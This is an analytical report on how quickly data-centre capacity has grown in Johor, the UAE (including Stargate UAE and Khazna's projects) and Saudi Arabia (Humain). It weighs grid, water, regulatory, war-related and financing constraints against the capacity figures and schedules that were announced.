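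TNB's Green Lane Pathway did the most to shorten the wait for power. It gives data-centre customers a single office for connection requests and a simpler approval process, which TNB says has cut connection times from 36 months to as little as 12. TNB had delivered 33 projects this way by March 2026, according to The Star's *TNB’s RM43bil grid modernisation gears up for rapid growth* (2026). TNB also concentrates new transmission spending in a few growth areas, including Johor, so that one set of upgrades can serve many customers.

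The 12 months is a best case, and the count of 33 doesn't show how long projects waited on average or how much power each received. Still, the Sedenak campus did get power within about a year, and Johor could hardly have grown from 94 MW to 898 MW in two years if most projects had waited three years for a connection. Lovely reported a JLL estimate that American developers wait four years on average.

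Some of this speed came from doing planned work early. Natazha Harris, who runs the state agency Invest Johor, told Mustaffa that TNB and the water company Ranhill SAJ had brought forward upgrades planned for 2030 or 2035. Each upgrade can be brought forward only once, so further growth requires lines and pipes that nobody had planned.

### Where the grid runs short

Demand and financing do not appear to be limiting Johor's growth. Only 0.7% of its colocation space was vacant in mid-2026, although some leased space may not yet have held computers. Seven banks lent DayOne another RM15 billion for Johor in October 2026, doubling its financing there to RM30 billion (about US$7.3 billion), according to Hsiao (2026) in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*.

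The grid is a more serious constraint. The research firm BMI expects connections to be a bigger bottleneck than power stations, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). TNB plans to spend RM43 billion on its network, but BMI notes that major grid projects usually take five to ten years. A developer can build a data centre in a year or two, so a new campus that needs a new high-voltage line may wait years after it is finished before it can run at full power.

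BMI forecasts that Johor's new data centres will need about 30 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year by 2031. That would be 18% of Peninsular Malaysia's supply, up from 6% in 2026, and the added demand would take more than 90% of the expected increase in generation. The forecast equals an average draw of about 3.4 GW, which implies roughly 3.1 to 4.1 GW of operational IT power, assuming a PUE (total facility power divided by IT power) of 1.4 and computers that use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average.

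To reach BMI's forecast from 1,110 MW in five years, Johor would have to add between 390 and 590 MW a year, which is about its pace since 2024. That would leave very little of the new power generation for homes and factories, unless the government adds more power stations than BMI expects.

The 40% in *Johor's data centres could consume 40% electricity demand by 2035*, by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, is a share of the state's own demand, so it is compatible with BMI's 18% of demand across the whole peninsula. Wood Mackenzie considers supply adequate in the near term but, like BMI, sees the network as a critical bottleneck. Its analyst Alvin Tan wrote in the full report, which EdgeProp quotes, that the question is increasingly where power is available, and that the grid is under the most pressure in the places that attract the most data centres. Two campuses in the same state could therefore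 wait very different lengths of time for power, depending on the spare capacity at the nearest substation.

### Tariffs, water and tighter approvals

Higher electricity prices have had little visible effect. Even with the 10% to 14% rise that analysts expected from the July 2025 tariff change, Malaysia would have one of the three lowest tariffs in Asia Pacific, according to Cushman & Wakefield. New construction is a better test than openings, because developers had already committed to the buildings that opened in the months after the change. Capacity under construction in Johor fell from 422 MW in mid-2025 to 315 MW in December, then rose to 602 MW in mid-2026. Allowing for capacity that opened in between, developers must have started building about 230 MW in the first six months after the change and about 500 MW in the next six.

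These estimates of new starts are rough. The same calculation for the second half of 2024 gives a negative number, so Cushman & Wakefield must sometimes drop or reclassify projects. The firm counts a site as under construction only if work has begun and the operator has announced an opening date. JLL's estimate for early 2026, in NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026), was 1,500 MW, presumably because it defines "under construction" more loosely. Still, a tariff that seriously deterred developers should have reduced new starts, and the estimates rose in the first half of 2026.

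Water is a more local problem. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, and AMRO estimates that every 100 MW of capacity needs about 4.2 million litres a day. At that rate the sites operating in Johor in mid-2026 would need 47 million litres a day. Sipalan's *Malaysia data centres warned to find new water sources* reports a warning from Malaysia's water regulator that three states can supply only 142 million of the 808 million litres a day that data-centre companies need.

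Much of this alarming gap probably comes from projects that developers will never build. By AMRO's estimate, 808 million litres would cool about 19 GW of data centres, about 17 times Johor's operational capacity. The 142 million litres would cool about 3.4 GW across the three states. That is enough for several years of growth if the water is in the right places, but far too little for everything developers have proposed. The government has said households come first, and Johor is building dams, riverside reservoirs and treatment plants, according to Dai Bieu Nhan Dan.

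Officials have also become more selective. AMRO reports that Johor rejected about 30% of the data-centre applications it received between June and October 2024, mostly because the operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. The rejected projects may have been larger or smaller than average, so their share of proposed megawatts could differ. National planning guidelines followed in November 2024, with zoning rules and buffer zones near homes. A broader national framework took effect in October 2025, according to Baker McKenzie (2025).

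By 2026 developers also needed approval from a federal Data Centre Task Force, which is meant partly to stop "phantom demand", where operators reserve far more power than they use and TNB builds equipment that may sit idle. Supply agreements now require operators to declare their demand year by year instead of reserving their maximum at the start (w.media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers*). The government also plans to penalise companies that leave reserved power or water unused (w.media's *Malaysia to penalize data center operators that over-reserve water, electricity*). These rules will slow speculative projects but could speed up serious ones by freeing grid capacity.

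The most demanding new rule, reported by BMI, requires new data centres in Malaysia to show that they have access to their own power and water before they connect to the grid. The energy minister was less strict in July 2026, saying that the government encourages data centres to generate electricity and rely less on the grid. If officials apply the rule strictly, a developer may have to arrange a power plant as well as a building, which could add years to a project.

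DayOne shows how large operators might respond. In June 2026 it signed contracts with TNB companies for about 1.5 GW of solar panels and 2.2 gigawatt-hours of batteries, according to the company. Solar panels in Malaysia produce perhaps a sixth of their peak output on average, so these would supply an average of about 250 MW, roughly half of what Nusajaya's computers could draw. The solar power also reaches the campus through the public grid, so it adds energy without relieving a crowded substation. On-site generation would do both, and in September 2026 DayOne began exploring up to 1.5 GW of it with TNB, but for a new development in Selangor, near Kuala Lumpur, not in Johor.

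### Objections from neighbours

Residents have also become an obstacle, though so far a small one. Protests in 2026 over a complex in southern Johor were the first against a data centre in Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). People near another site, in the Eco Botanic estate, told Mustaffa they worried about noise, power lines and the resale value of their homes. One owner had received only two enquiries in six months. The data centre may not be the cause, because Johor had more unsold completed homes than any other Malaysian state.

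The power lines could be harder to justify to residents than the data centres. The Straits Times used map data and satellite images to find more than 200 transmission towers around Iskandar Puteri. It estimated that about a fifth had gone up since late 2025, but could not tell how many served data centres. TNB must build more lines to relieve the grid, so opposition to pylons would slow the work Johor needs most. Mustaffa reports no project that residents have stopped, and Invest Johor still had 65 projects at various stages of approval in November 2026.

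### Can TNB connect every approved site within a year?

TNB and the government are much more confident than BMI. On 27 October 2026, three days after Xinhua reported BMI's forecast, TNB pledged to connect approved data centres within one year (The Star, *TNB pledges to connect approved data centres to the grid*, 2026). In February, the prime minister had told parliament that electricity and water were sufficient for existing data centres and approved projects, and that Malaysia had restricted new non-AI data centres (Amin, *Non-AI data centre investments curbed over water, energy concerns*, 2026). At the end of November, *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data* (Zulkifli, 2026) reported an assurance that the national energy supply would be adequate for the next two years.

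These assurances are compatible with the warnings because they cover a shorter period and fewer projects. The government's assurance runs to late 2028, while BMI's forecast is for 2031. TNB's promise applies only to approved sites, and officials can keep it by refusing or delaying projects where the grid is full. A developer could wait three years for approval and another year for a connection, and TNB would still have met its target. Some sites will also need lines that take five years or more to build, so a simplified procedure can't connect them within 12 months.

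Johor's growth looks fairly secure for the next year or two. The 602 MW under construction in mid-2026 would bring it to about 1.7 GW and, at the pace of early 2026, would take around 17 months to open. Some of it will open late, as happened in 2024. Growth after that depends on projects that still need approval, and on whether TNB can finish new substations and lines before it runs out of upgrades to bring forward. Johor could plausibly add 400 MW a year until 2028, but keeping that up until 2031 would require the grid to expand much faster than BMI expects.

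## How fast has the United Arab Emirates built, and what has war changed?

The United Arab Emirates had about 376 MW of operational capacity in October 2025, up from about 204 MW at the start of 2023. That is an increase of about 62 MW a year, less than a sixth of Johor's recent pace. The country's reputation for fast building comes mainly from Stargate UAE, an AI data-centre project near Abu Dhabi whose first 200 MW was due in 2026. By 5 December 2026, neither the developer nor its partners appeared to have announced that this capacity had power. The war that began in February 2026 damaged other data centres in the Gulf and led officials to rethink the larger campus around Stargate UAE, but nobody has shown that it delayed the first 200 MW.

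### Operational capacity before and after 2020

Most of the UAE's data centres are in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, two of its seven emirates. No authority appears to publish a series of capacity figures for the country or for either emirate. The nearest substitute is a set of surveys by the property firm Knight Frank, which draw partly on DC Byte's data.

Around mid-2023, Knight Frank's *MENA Region Data Centre Market Report* counted 80 MW of live IT capacity in Dubai and 128 MW in Abu Dhabi. A few months later, the firm's *Data Centres The MENA Report* (2023) put the whole country at 235.3 MW, 15.3% more than at the start of that year. Knight Frank's *Capital costs to develop EMEA data centre pipeline reach US$ 562 billion* (2025) gave a little over 376 MW in October 2025, including 19.2 MW added that year. These growth figures imply about 204 MW at the start of 2023 and about 357 MW at the start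 of 2025.

| Date | Operational capacity (MW) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 85 | Rough estimate, explained below |
| Start of 2023 | About 204 | Calculated from the 15.3% growth |
| About mid-2023 | 208 | Dubai and Abu Dhabi only |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 235 | Whole country |
| End of 2024 | About 357 | Calculated from the 19.2 MW added |
| October 2025 | 376 | Whole country |

The estimate for 2020 comes from subtracting capacity that opened later. Amazon opened its UAE cloud region in August 2022 and had 48 MW there by mid-2023. Gulf Data Hub, another large operator, opened two buildings totalling 28 MW in 2021 and 2022, according to S&P Global (2025). Khazna Data Centres, the largest operator, had 40 MW in 2020, according to MEED's *Khazna expects to build more 100MW scale data centres*, and 87 MW in Knight Frank's mid-2023 count. Subtracting these additions from 208 MW leaves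 about 85 MW. The true figure could be higher, because Khazna took over some existing buildings in a 2021 merger.

Figures for earlier years are even scarcer, but the market was clearly small. Equinix opened a 5.58 MW data centre in Dubai in 2013, and ten years later that building alone still made the company Dubai's seventh-largest operator.

Growth was fastest between late 2023 and the end of 2024, when about 122 MW opened, or roughly 100 MW a year. It then slowed sharply, to 19 MW in roughly the first nine months of 2025, while Johor added nearly 500 MW over the full year. The timing of large projects probably explains the slowdown. In 2023 Khazna had four buildings totalling 104.7 MW under construction and due in late 2024, and most of its next group was not due until 2026. Weak demand doesn't explain the slowdown, since only 2.4% of the UAE's capacity was vacant in October 2025, compared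 with 9% two years earlier and an average of 26% in the late 2010s.

These totals are given to decimal places but are less certain than that. In the mid-2023 report, the capacities of Dubai's individual operators add up to 92 MW, not 80 MW. According to the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, Cushman & Wakefield's 2025 comparison of world markets gave the UAE "more than 250 MW", a third less than Knight Frank's figure.

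Knight Frank's own figures also conflict. Its *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026), published in January, lists 434 MW for Abu Dhabi alone in 2025. Dubai had at least 80 MW, so Abu Dhabi's share of the 376 MW in October cannot have been much more than 296 MW. About 140 MW would have had to open in the last weeks of the year, and no known project was that large and that close to completion. The January report includes data centres that companies build for themselves, but the 2023 surveys also counted Amazon's, so including them explains the gap only if the October survey was narrower.

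### Why Khazna's own figures look larger

The published capacity of Khazna, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, seems to rise and then fall. Khazna told MEED that it had grown from 40 MW in 2020 to 126 MW in early 2022 and more than 300 MW by the end of 2023. Its chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, gave a figure of 360 MW in October 2024 (Cabral, 2024, *Abu Dhabi's Khazna unveils UAE's largest data centre*). In 2025, Petroleum Economist's *UAE studies AI power needs as high gas demand strains energy mix* put Khazna's 25 data centres in the country at 230 MW.

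The higher figures for Khazna almost certainly include buildings under construction, since there is no sign that it closed a third of its capacity in between. Zawya's *Khazna Data Centres hits 650MW operational capacity in UAE* (2025) breaks the 650 MW in its title into about 250 MW in operation and 400 MW still being built. In mid-2023, Knight Frank counted 87 MW of live Khazna capacity and another 140 MW under construction.

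On the stricter count, Khazna grew from 87 MW in mid-2023 to about 250 MW in October 2025, or about 72 MW a year, so it accounts for most of the country's growth in that period. The 250 MW is 66% of Knight Frank's national total, a smaller share than the 74% or so that Al Naqbi claimed in 2024.

Until recently the UAE's data centres were also small. Gulf Data Hub's four buildings from 2021 to 2023 have 12 to 16 MW each. The first two buildings at Stargate UAE are meant to have about 100 MW each, so finishing them would add more than half as much capacity as the whole country had in late 2025.

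### Stargate UAE, from announcement to December 2026

The presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled the project in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5 GW campus covering 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), which G42 would build and operate with American companies. Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster inside that campus, and G42's partners in it are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that 200 MW would go live in 2026.

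Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* dates the start of land clearing to 9 June 2025, although the American announcement referred to "breaking ground" in May. Preparation may have begun much earlier. In October 2025 Al Naqbi praised what Khazna, which is developing the site, had achieved "in just 12 months", a period that starts seven months before the unveiling. The June date is better for comparisons because Epoch AI uses the same starting point for American campuses.

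G42 gave its first detailed progress report that October. According to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), the company had ordered all the equipment with long delivery times, received the first mechanical systems and was well advanced on the structural work. It still expected to deliver 200 MW in 2026 and the full 1 GW within three years. Satellite images from 16 November 2025 partly confirm this account. They show two buildings under construction but no clear evidence of work on the other eight that a 1 GW cluster would need.

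The target became more specific in December 2025, when Khaldoon Al Mubarak said the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. He runs Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, a shareholder in G42. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported that more than 5,000 people were then working on the site and that builders had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete.

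That date had changed by 5 June 2026, when TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported an opening "before the end of this year". The third quarter passed without an announcement. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still said the 200 MW was expected in 2026, and on 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) said it was "supposed to be live this year".

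On 18 November 2026 Epoch AI listed the site as under construction, with no operational capacity. It projected that both buildings would open on 1 December. The latest high-resolution image on its page is from November 2025, so the listing of zero capacity is not a recent observation. The buildings could have had some power by early December without outsiders knowing.

If they did not, the project had gone almost 18 months from land clearing without first power. An opening at the end of September would have come just under 16 months after clearing, the same as at Abilene and New Carlisle. An opening on 31 December would come almost 19 months after clearing, which is slower than the fastest American campuses but far quicker than the 34 months DayOne's site in Batam took. At 200 MW in 19 months, the project would be adding about 130 MW a year, roughly twice the whole country's earlier pace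 but little more than a third of New Carlisle's or Abilene's.

The original promise specified only the year 2026, so missing the third quarter did not break it. The large American campuses also slipped by a few months.

The full cluster is harder to date. Epoch AI's median estimate for reaching 1 GW of IT power is January 2028, about 31 months after land clearing. G42's three-year timeline would end in October 2028. Epoch AI's most optimistic case assumed that builders would start all eight remaining buildings in December 2025 and finish them in 18 months. Nobody outside the project has published evidence that this happened.

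### The delay at Ajman

Khazna's previous flagship, QAJ1, gives reason to doubt the company's schedules. It is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, a small emirate north of Dubai. Jain's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* dates the ground-breaking to May 2024. Khazna presented the project at a Dubai technology fair that October, and Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* reported its promise that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025.

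The schedule was unclear from the start. MEED's *Construction begins on Khazna data centre in Ajman* (2024) reported in October 2024 that the contractor, Laing O'Rourke, had started work and that the building would take 15 months. That would mean completion in January 2026, after Khazna's own deadline, if the 15 months began in October, but in August 2025, within the deadline, if they began in May 2024.

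By April 2025 Khazna had postponed the first phase to December 2026, according to MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects*. That is a delay of about 15 months, and the company had accepted it ten months before the war began. Khazna gave no reason at the time. The steel frame was already complete, so the structure was probably not the cause. The building's liquid cooling for AI chips could have been, because Khazna had not installed such cooling at this scale before, but the company has not confirmed this.

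The December date may apply to only part of the site. Jain lists a first phase of 30 MW, with Microsoft as the main tenant. If only that phase opens, Khazna will have taken 31 months from ground-breaking to deliver less than a third of the capacity it promised in 15 months.

| Khazna project | MW | Work began | Earlier due date | Latest due date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajman (QAJ1) | 100 | May 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | December 2026, first phase |
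| AUH8, Abu Dhabi | 30 | By April 2025 | August 2026 | October or November 2026 |
| AUH4, Abu Dhabi | 30 | By April 2025 | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 200 | June 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | End of 2026 |

These projects total 360 MW, close to the 400 MW that Khazna said it was building in October 2025, so nearly all the capacity Khazna was building was due in the last quarter of 2026. If everything opened on time, the country would almost double its operational capacity within three months, but 2026 would be another slow year if most of it slipped into 2027.

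Stargate UAE has moved faster than Ajman did. In November 2025, Epoch AI thought Stargate UAE's two buildings were three to six months behind Ajman's, although work on them had begun about a year later. This is the best independent evidence that the project is quick by local standards. Epoch AI used the comparison to support its December 2026 forecast for both sites, so another delay at Ajman would also weaken the forecast for Stargate UAE.

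### What lets the UAE build quickly

Money is easier to arrange in the UAE than in most markets. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Two Abu Dhabi banks arranged a ten-year, $2.62 billion credit facility for Khazna, according to Zawya's *UAE's Khazna secures $2.62bln facility to expand data centre footprint*. Al Naqbi put the average construction cost at $8 million to $12 million per megawatt, so the loan alone could pay for 220 to 330 MW of buildings.

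Chips cost much more than the buildings. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the full 1 GW cluster at $37.9 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. Chip supply depends on American export licences, and an investor that needed a quick return might wait for those before building. G42 started immediately, and its state backing probably made the risk of building without licences easier to bear.

Having one developer removes some of the usual waiting. Khazna did not have to assemble the site from many landowners, and it overlapped stages that builders often complete one after another. In October 2025 it was still finalising the electrical and cooling design while the structures went up and factories produced the first modules. The large workforce of 5,000 people for 200 MW, or 25 per megawatt, also helped.

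The Ajman site shows that these advantages don't guarantee speed. It has the same developer and much of the same financial support, but it is more than a year late. Stargate UAE has more political attention, and possibly first claim on workers and equipment. If Khazna moved workers or machinery from Ajman to Abu Dhabi, it sped up Stargate UAE partly by delaying Ajman, but there is no public evidence either way.

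Building early is also less risky for a developer when its owner's home government has committed to buying computing. Knight Frank describes a $13 billion digital programme in Abu Dhabi that requires government bodies to use cloud services under national control.

### Can the grid supply 5 GW?

The campus is to use nuclear, solar and gas power. Data centres need power around the clock, and gas and nuclear plants can supply it at night, when solar panels produce nothing. Knight Frank found in 2023 that developers in the region could get new high-capacity supply points from the grid sooner than in some mature European markets. Dubai's utility opened 17 substations in 2022.

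The full campus could still use power equal to a quarter of current national demand, Zanon (2026) estimates in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The UAE generates about 166 TWh a year, according to a speaker in Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week 2025* (2025). A campus drawing 5 GW all year would use 44 TWh, or 26% of that.

If the 5 GW is total facility power and the campus uses 60% to 80% of it on average, its share of current generation falls to between 16% and 21%. If the 5 GW is IT power, cooling and losses at a PUE of 1.4 would raise maximum demand to 7 GW, or 37% of current generation. The first 200 MW would need only about 1.5%, even at full use and the same PUE.

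Power is therefore unlikely to explain a delay to the first two buildings unless the local connection is late, but it could well limit later phases. On 27 May 2025, twelve days after the campus was unveiled, the energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, warned of a widening gap between electricity supply and demand. He called demand from data centres "overwhelming", even for a country like the UAE, according to Argus Media's *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars* (2025).

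### What the war damaged

After American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times (11 September 2026). Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later.

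No public figure shows how many megawatts the attacks put out of use. Knight Frank's 2023 count gave Amazon 48 MW in the UAE, equal to about 13% of the national total in 2025. If Amazon had not expanded since the count, the direct loss was at most 48 MW, and probably less. The damage would barely change national capacity figures, even though it interrupted services for months.

Cloud companies spread each region's computers across several data centres with separate power and cooling, so that one can take over if another fails. This works well against a fire or a power cut but less well against an enemy that can strike several sites in the same month, which is partly why the disruption was serious.

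In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map that they claimed showed its location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had targeted during the war. There is no public report of damage to the site.

### The redesign, and what is known about delay

Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5 GW project. Four of them said it would now probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were also considering air defences, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Some buildings could go underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, could go inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, so the mountain sites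 would probably be in the northern and north-eastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah.

Stargate UAE itself is less affected. Two of the sources expected work on the 1 GW cluster to continue, with some changes to protect it from air attack, and the remaining 4 GW of the project to be dispersed to other sites. There was no clear sign of construction on those 4 GW.

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review" in line with security and resilience standards. This is consistent with what the sources said, because G42 could be building the first cluster on schedule while officials redesign everything after it. OpenAI also reported good progress. But both companies have an interest in reassuring customers and investors, and neither gave a new opening date.

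There is little evidence that the war caused delays. Ajman's long delay came before the war. OGN's *Khazna* reports that contractors at AUH8 had resumed work by April 2026 after a temporary suspension, and that the expected completion had moved from August to October or November. The timing suggests that the war was the cause, but OGN does not give one. The opening date for Stargate UAE became vaguer between December 2025 and June 2026, a period that includes the first months of fighting. Added protection, disrupted shipping or absent workers could each have caused delays, but so could the ordinary problems of installing equipment in two very large buildings. Reuters could not determine how the redesign would affect costs or schedules.

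The effect on later phases is easier to predict, though still a guess. Dispersing them would probably slow construction, because every site would need land, grid connections and defences, and the project would lose much of the benefit of one workforce and one set of contractors in one place. Khazna's smaller projects have not been quicker to build. If AUH8 opened in the autumn, it took about 18 months to deliver 30 MW, and Stargate UAE's 200 MW had been under construction for about as long. The remaining 4 GW would require more than 130 sites of 30 MW each, so the planners will presumably choose larger ones. Underground halls would take longer still, because excavation has to come before almost everything else.

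Spreading the capacity across several sites could make it easier to power, because the sites could draw on different parts of the grid and the UAE would not have to deliver 5 GW to a single place. But demand could fall if American companies became reluctant to put expensive chips within range of Iranian missiles. G42 would have few other large tenants to replace them, because the American announcement reserved the campus for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology.

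Knight Frank forecast in January, before the war, that Abu Dhabi would reach 798 MW in 2026 and 1,117 MW in 2027. Abu Dhabi looks unable to reach even the 2026 figure, which requires 364 MW of new capacity in one year. The first two Stargate buildings, AUH4 and AUH8 would together supply only 260 MW. In November 2025, Microsoft and G42 announced another 200 MW, to come online through Khazna before the end of 2026, but according to Jain they had not confirmed its location as of April 2026. Some of it may overlap with sites already under construction.

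## How much of Saudi Arabia's announced capacity is running?

Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data-centre capacity in operation in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. Humain, the state-owned AI company leading the country's expansion, plans to build more than 6 GW by 2034. Counting only Humain's plans, the 467 MW is about 7% of operating and planned capacity combined, and any other company's plans would lower that share. The country has added roughly 94 MW a year since 2021, which is more than the UAE's 62 MW but less than a quarter of Johor's recent pace. To reach its 2030 target, Humain alone would have to add nearly five times as much each year as the whole country has averaged.

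### The official series

The figures come from *Saudi Arabia Ranks Second Globally in Data Center Market Attractiveness* (2026), by the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT), which gives operational capacity for 2021, 2025 and early 2026 but does not specify whether it means IT power. It probably does, because the ministry's figure for March 2025 was close to an estimate of IT capacity for the year before. The ministry's figure was 300 MW, according to Ismail's *Saudi Arabia leads MENA with 86% of regional data center capacity* (2025), and Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, writing for the Saudi energy research centre KAPSARC, put IT capacity at 290.5 MW in 2024. If the ministry is counting total facility power instead, the 467 MW would be about 330 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4.

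| Date | Operational capacity (MW) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, month not given | 68 | Official total |
| 2024 | 290.5 | IT power of 58 sites |
| March 2025 | 300 | Official total |
| End of 2025 | 440 | Official total |
| First quarter of 2026 | 467 | Official total, more than 60 sites |

If the 68 MW figure dates from the end of 2021, the country added 399 MW in four and a quarter years, averaging 94 MW a year, or 57% annual growth. If it dates from the start of 2021, the averages fall to 76 MW and 44%.

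Saudi capacity rose by about 74 MW a year from 2021 to 2024, then by about 150 MW in 2025, with nearly all of the 2025 increase coming after March. Humain's new campuses can't explain that jump, because the first were not due until 2026. Ordinary cloud and colocation projects might explain it, but the ministry's release does not name the sites that opened, so some of the increase could also come from counting facilities that were previously left out.

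Some official claims deserve caution. Ismail reports the ministry's statement that capacity had grown fivefold since 2017, which implies 60 MW in that year and almost no growth until 2021. The same article puts Saudi Arabia's share of the Middle East's capacity at 86%. If Saudi Arabia had 300 MW, the rest of the region would have about 50 MW combined, but Knight Frank's figures imply that the UAE alone had about 357 MW at the end of 2024.

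MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026) still gave the first-quarter figure in August 2026. The ministry's investor brochure from the same month, *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), gives about 470 MW on one page and "500MW+" on another. If the country keeps adding 27 MW a quarter, as it did at the start of the year, it will have about 550 MW at the end of 2026.

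### What Humain promised, and what has happened

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, set up Humain in May 2025. According to EnterpriseAM, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told the Financial Times soon afterwards that the company would build 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034 for about $77 billion. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) gives the 2034 target as "over 6 GW", and the calculations here use 6 GW.

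| Project | Announced | Promised date | MW | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEOM campus, with DataVolt | February 2025 | First phase by 2028 | 1,500 | Work on the first 100 MW began in August 2026, due in 2028 |
| First sites, Riyadh and Dammam | August 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Up to 100 each | Openings unconfirmed |
| Sites with AirTrunk | October 2025 | None reported | 250 at the first | Contractors were preparing bids in April 2026 |
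| Venture with AMD and Cisco | November 2025 | 100 MW in 2026, 1 GW by 2030 | Up to 1,000 | One cluster live, size not published |
| Site with xAI | November 2025 | None reported | 500 | Location undisclosed when announced, progress unclear |
| Data centres built by MIS | December 2025 | About early 2027 for the first 50 MW | 250 | 50 MW under way, 200 MW added to the contract in August 2026 |
| Al-Saad campus, near Riyadh | December 2025 | 1 GW in 2027 | 6,000 | Infrastructure contract awarded, first 100 MW building out to tender |

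The rows overlap, so their total would overstate Humain's plans. The 250 MW figure, for instance, also appears in a loan agreement, the next phase of the AMD venture and a deal with the cloud company Together AI. The builder, lender, chip supplier and tenant of a single set of halls may each announce the same megawatts.

Most of the capacity planned for Humain's first two sites was probably late. *Saudi's Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (Bloomberg Law, 26 August 2025) reported that the company had broken ground in Riyadh and Dammam and would open both sites in the second quarter of 2026. That left ten months from the report to the end of the quarter, while Abilene and New Carlisle each took 16 months to reach first power. If both sites had opened at 100 MW, the national total would have reached nearly 670 MW by mid-2026. The "500MW+" in the August brochure is only a minimum,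 but a ministry trying to attract investors is unlikely to have left out another 170 MW.

Humain has AI systems running. On 31 August 2026, AMD (2026) announced that a cluster of its MI355X chips was serving customers in Saudi Arabia, but did not give the cluster's location or power. Amin expected to deploy 13,000 AMD chips during the year, according to MENA Startup Digest's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN Bring Largest AMD Inference Cluster Outside US Online*.

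Two of Humain's other plans suggest roughly how much power those chips need. Its initial 50 MW data centre was to hold 18,000 Nvidia chips, or 2.8 kilowatts per chip. In October 2026 it announced an 84 MW expansion with about 27,000 Nvidia chips (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026), or 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At those rates, 13,000 chips would need about 36 to 40 MW. The venture with AMD and Cisco was supposed to start with 100 MW in 2026, according to Hundt, Feldman and colleagues' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). AMD now expects the next phase, of up to 250 MW, to start coming online in the second half of 2027.

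### The two giant campuses

Humain's largest project is at Al-Saad, which MEED Projects' *Humain* places about 130 km east of Riyadh. Humain plans six plots of 1 GW each on 24 square kilometres. MEED Projects recorded no progress on the site in May 2026 and gave a completion date of November 2029. Middle East AI News (2026), a trade newsletter, reports that construction began in March and that Humain promised 1 GW there in 2027. Both accounts of the work so far could be right if only minor earthworks had started.

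Judging by its contracts, Humain seems unlikely to reach 1 GW in 2027. It hired a contractor for the campus's roads, pipes and power network only in September 2026 (MEED, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026). It then invited bids for a first building of 100 MW, with an option for another 100 MW (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). If Humain signs that contract in early 2027 and the builder takes 16 months, as at the big American campuses, the first 100 MW, a sixtieth of the planned 6 GW, will open in mid-2028.

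The NEOM site is slightly further along. NEOM is the development zone that the Saudi government is building on the Red Sea. In February 2025 the developer DataVolt agreed to build a 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, NEOM's industrial city, with a first phase due by 2028. NEOM announced in *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026) that construction had begun on the first phase, which it put at 360 MW. Only the 100 MW being developed with Humain has a 2028 date. An opening in 2028 would be 16 to 28 months after construction began. DataVolt wants to go faster, according to Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026). In October, Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported that the campus had its first customer, the cloud company Nebius.

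### Money and customers

Humain began with state money but can no longer count on as much of it. Kurt Davis of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF has asked its companies to draw less on the state. Humain is preparing to go public by 2029. In the meantime, Amin told Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, that he wants outside investors and lenders to provide 70% of Humain's financing.

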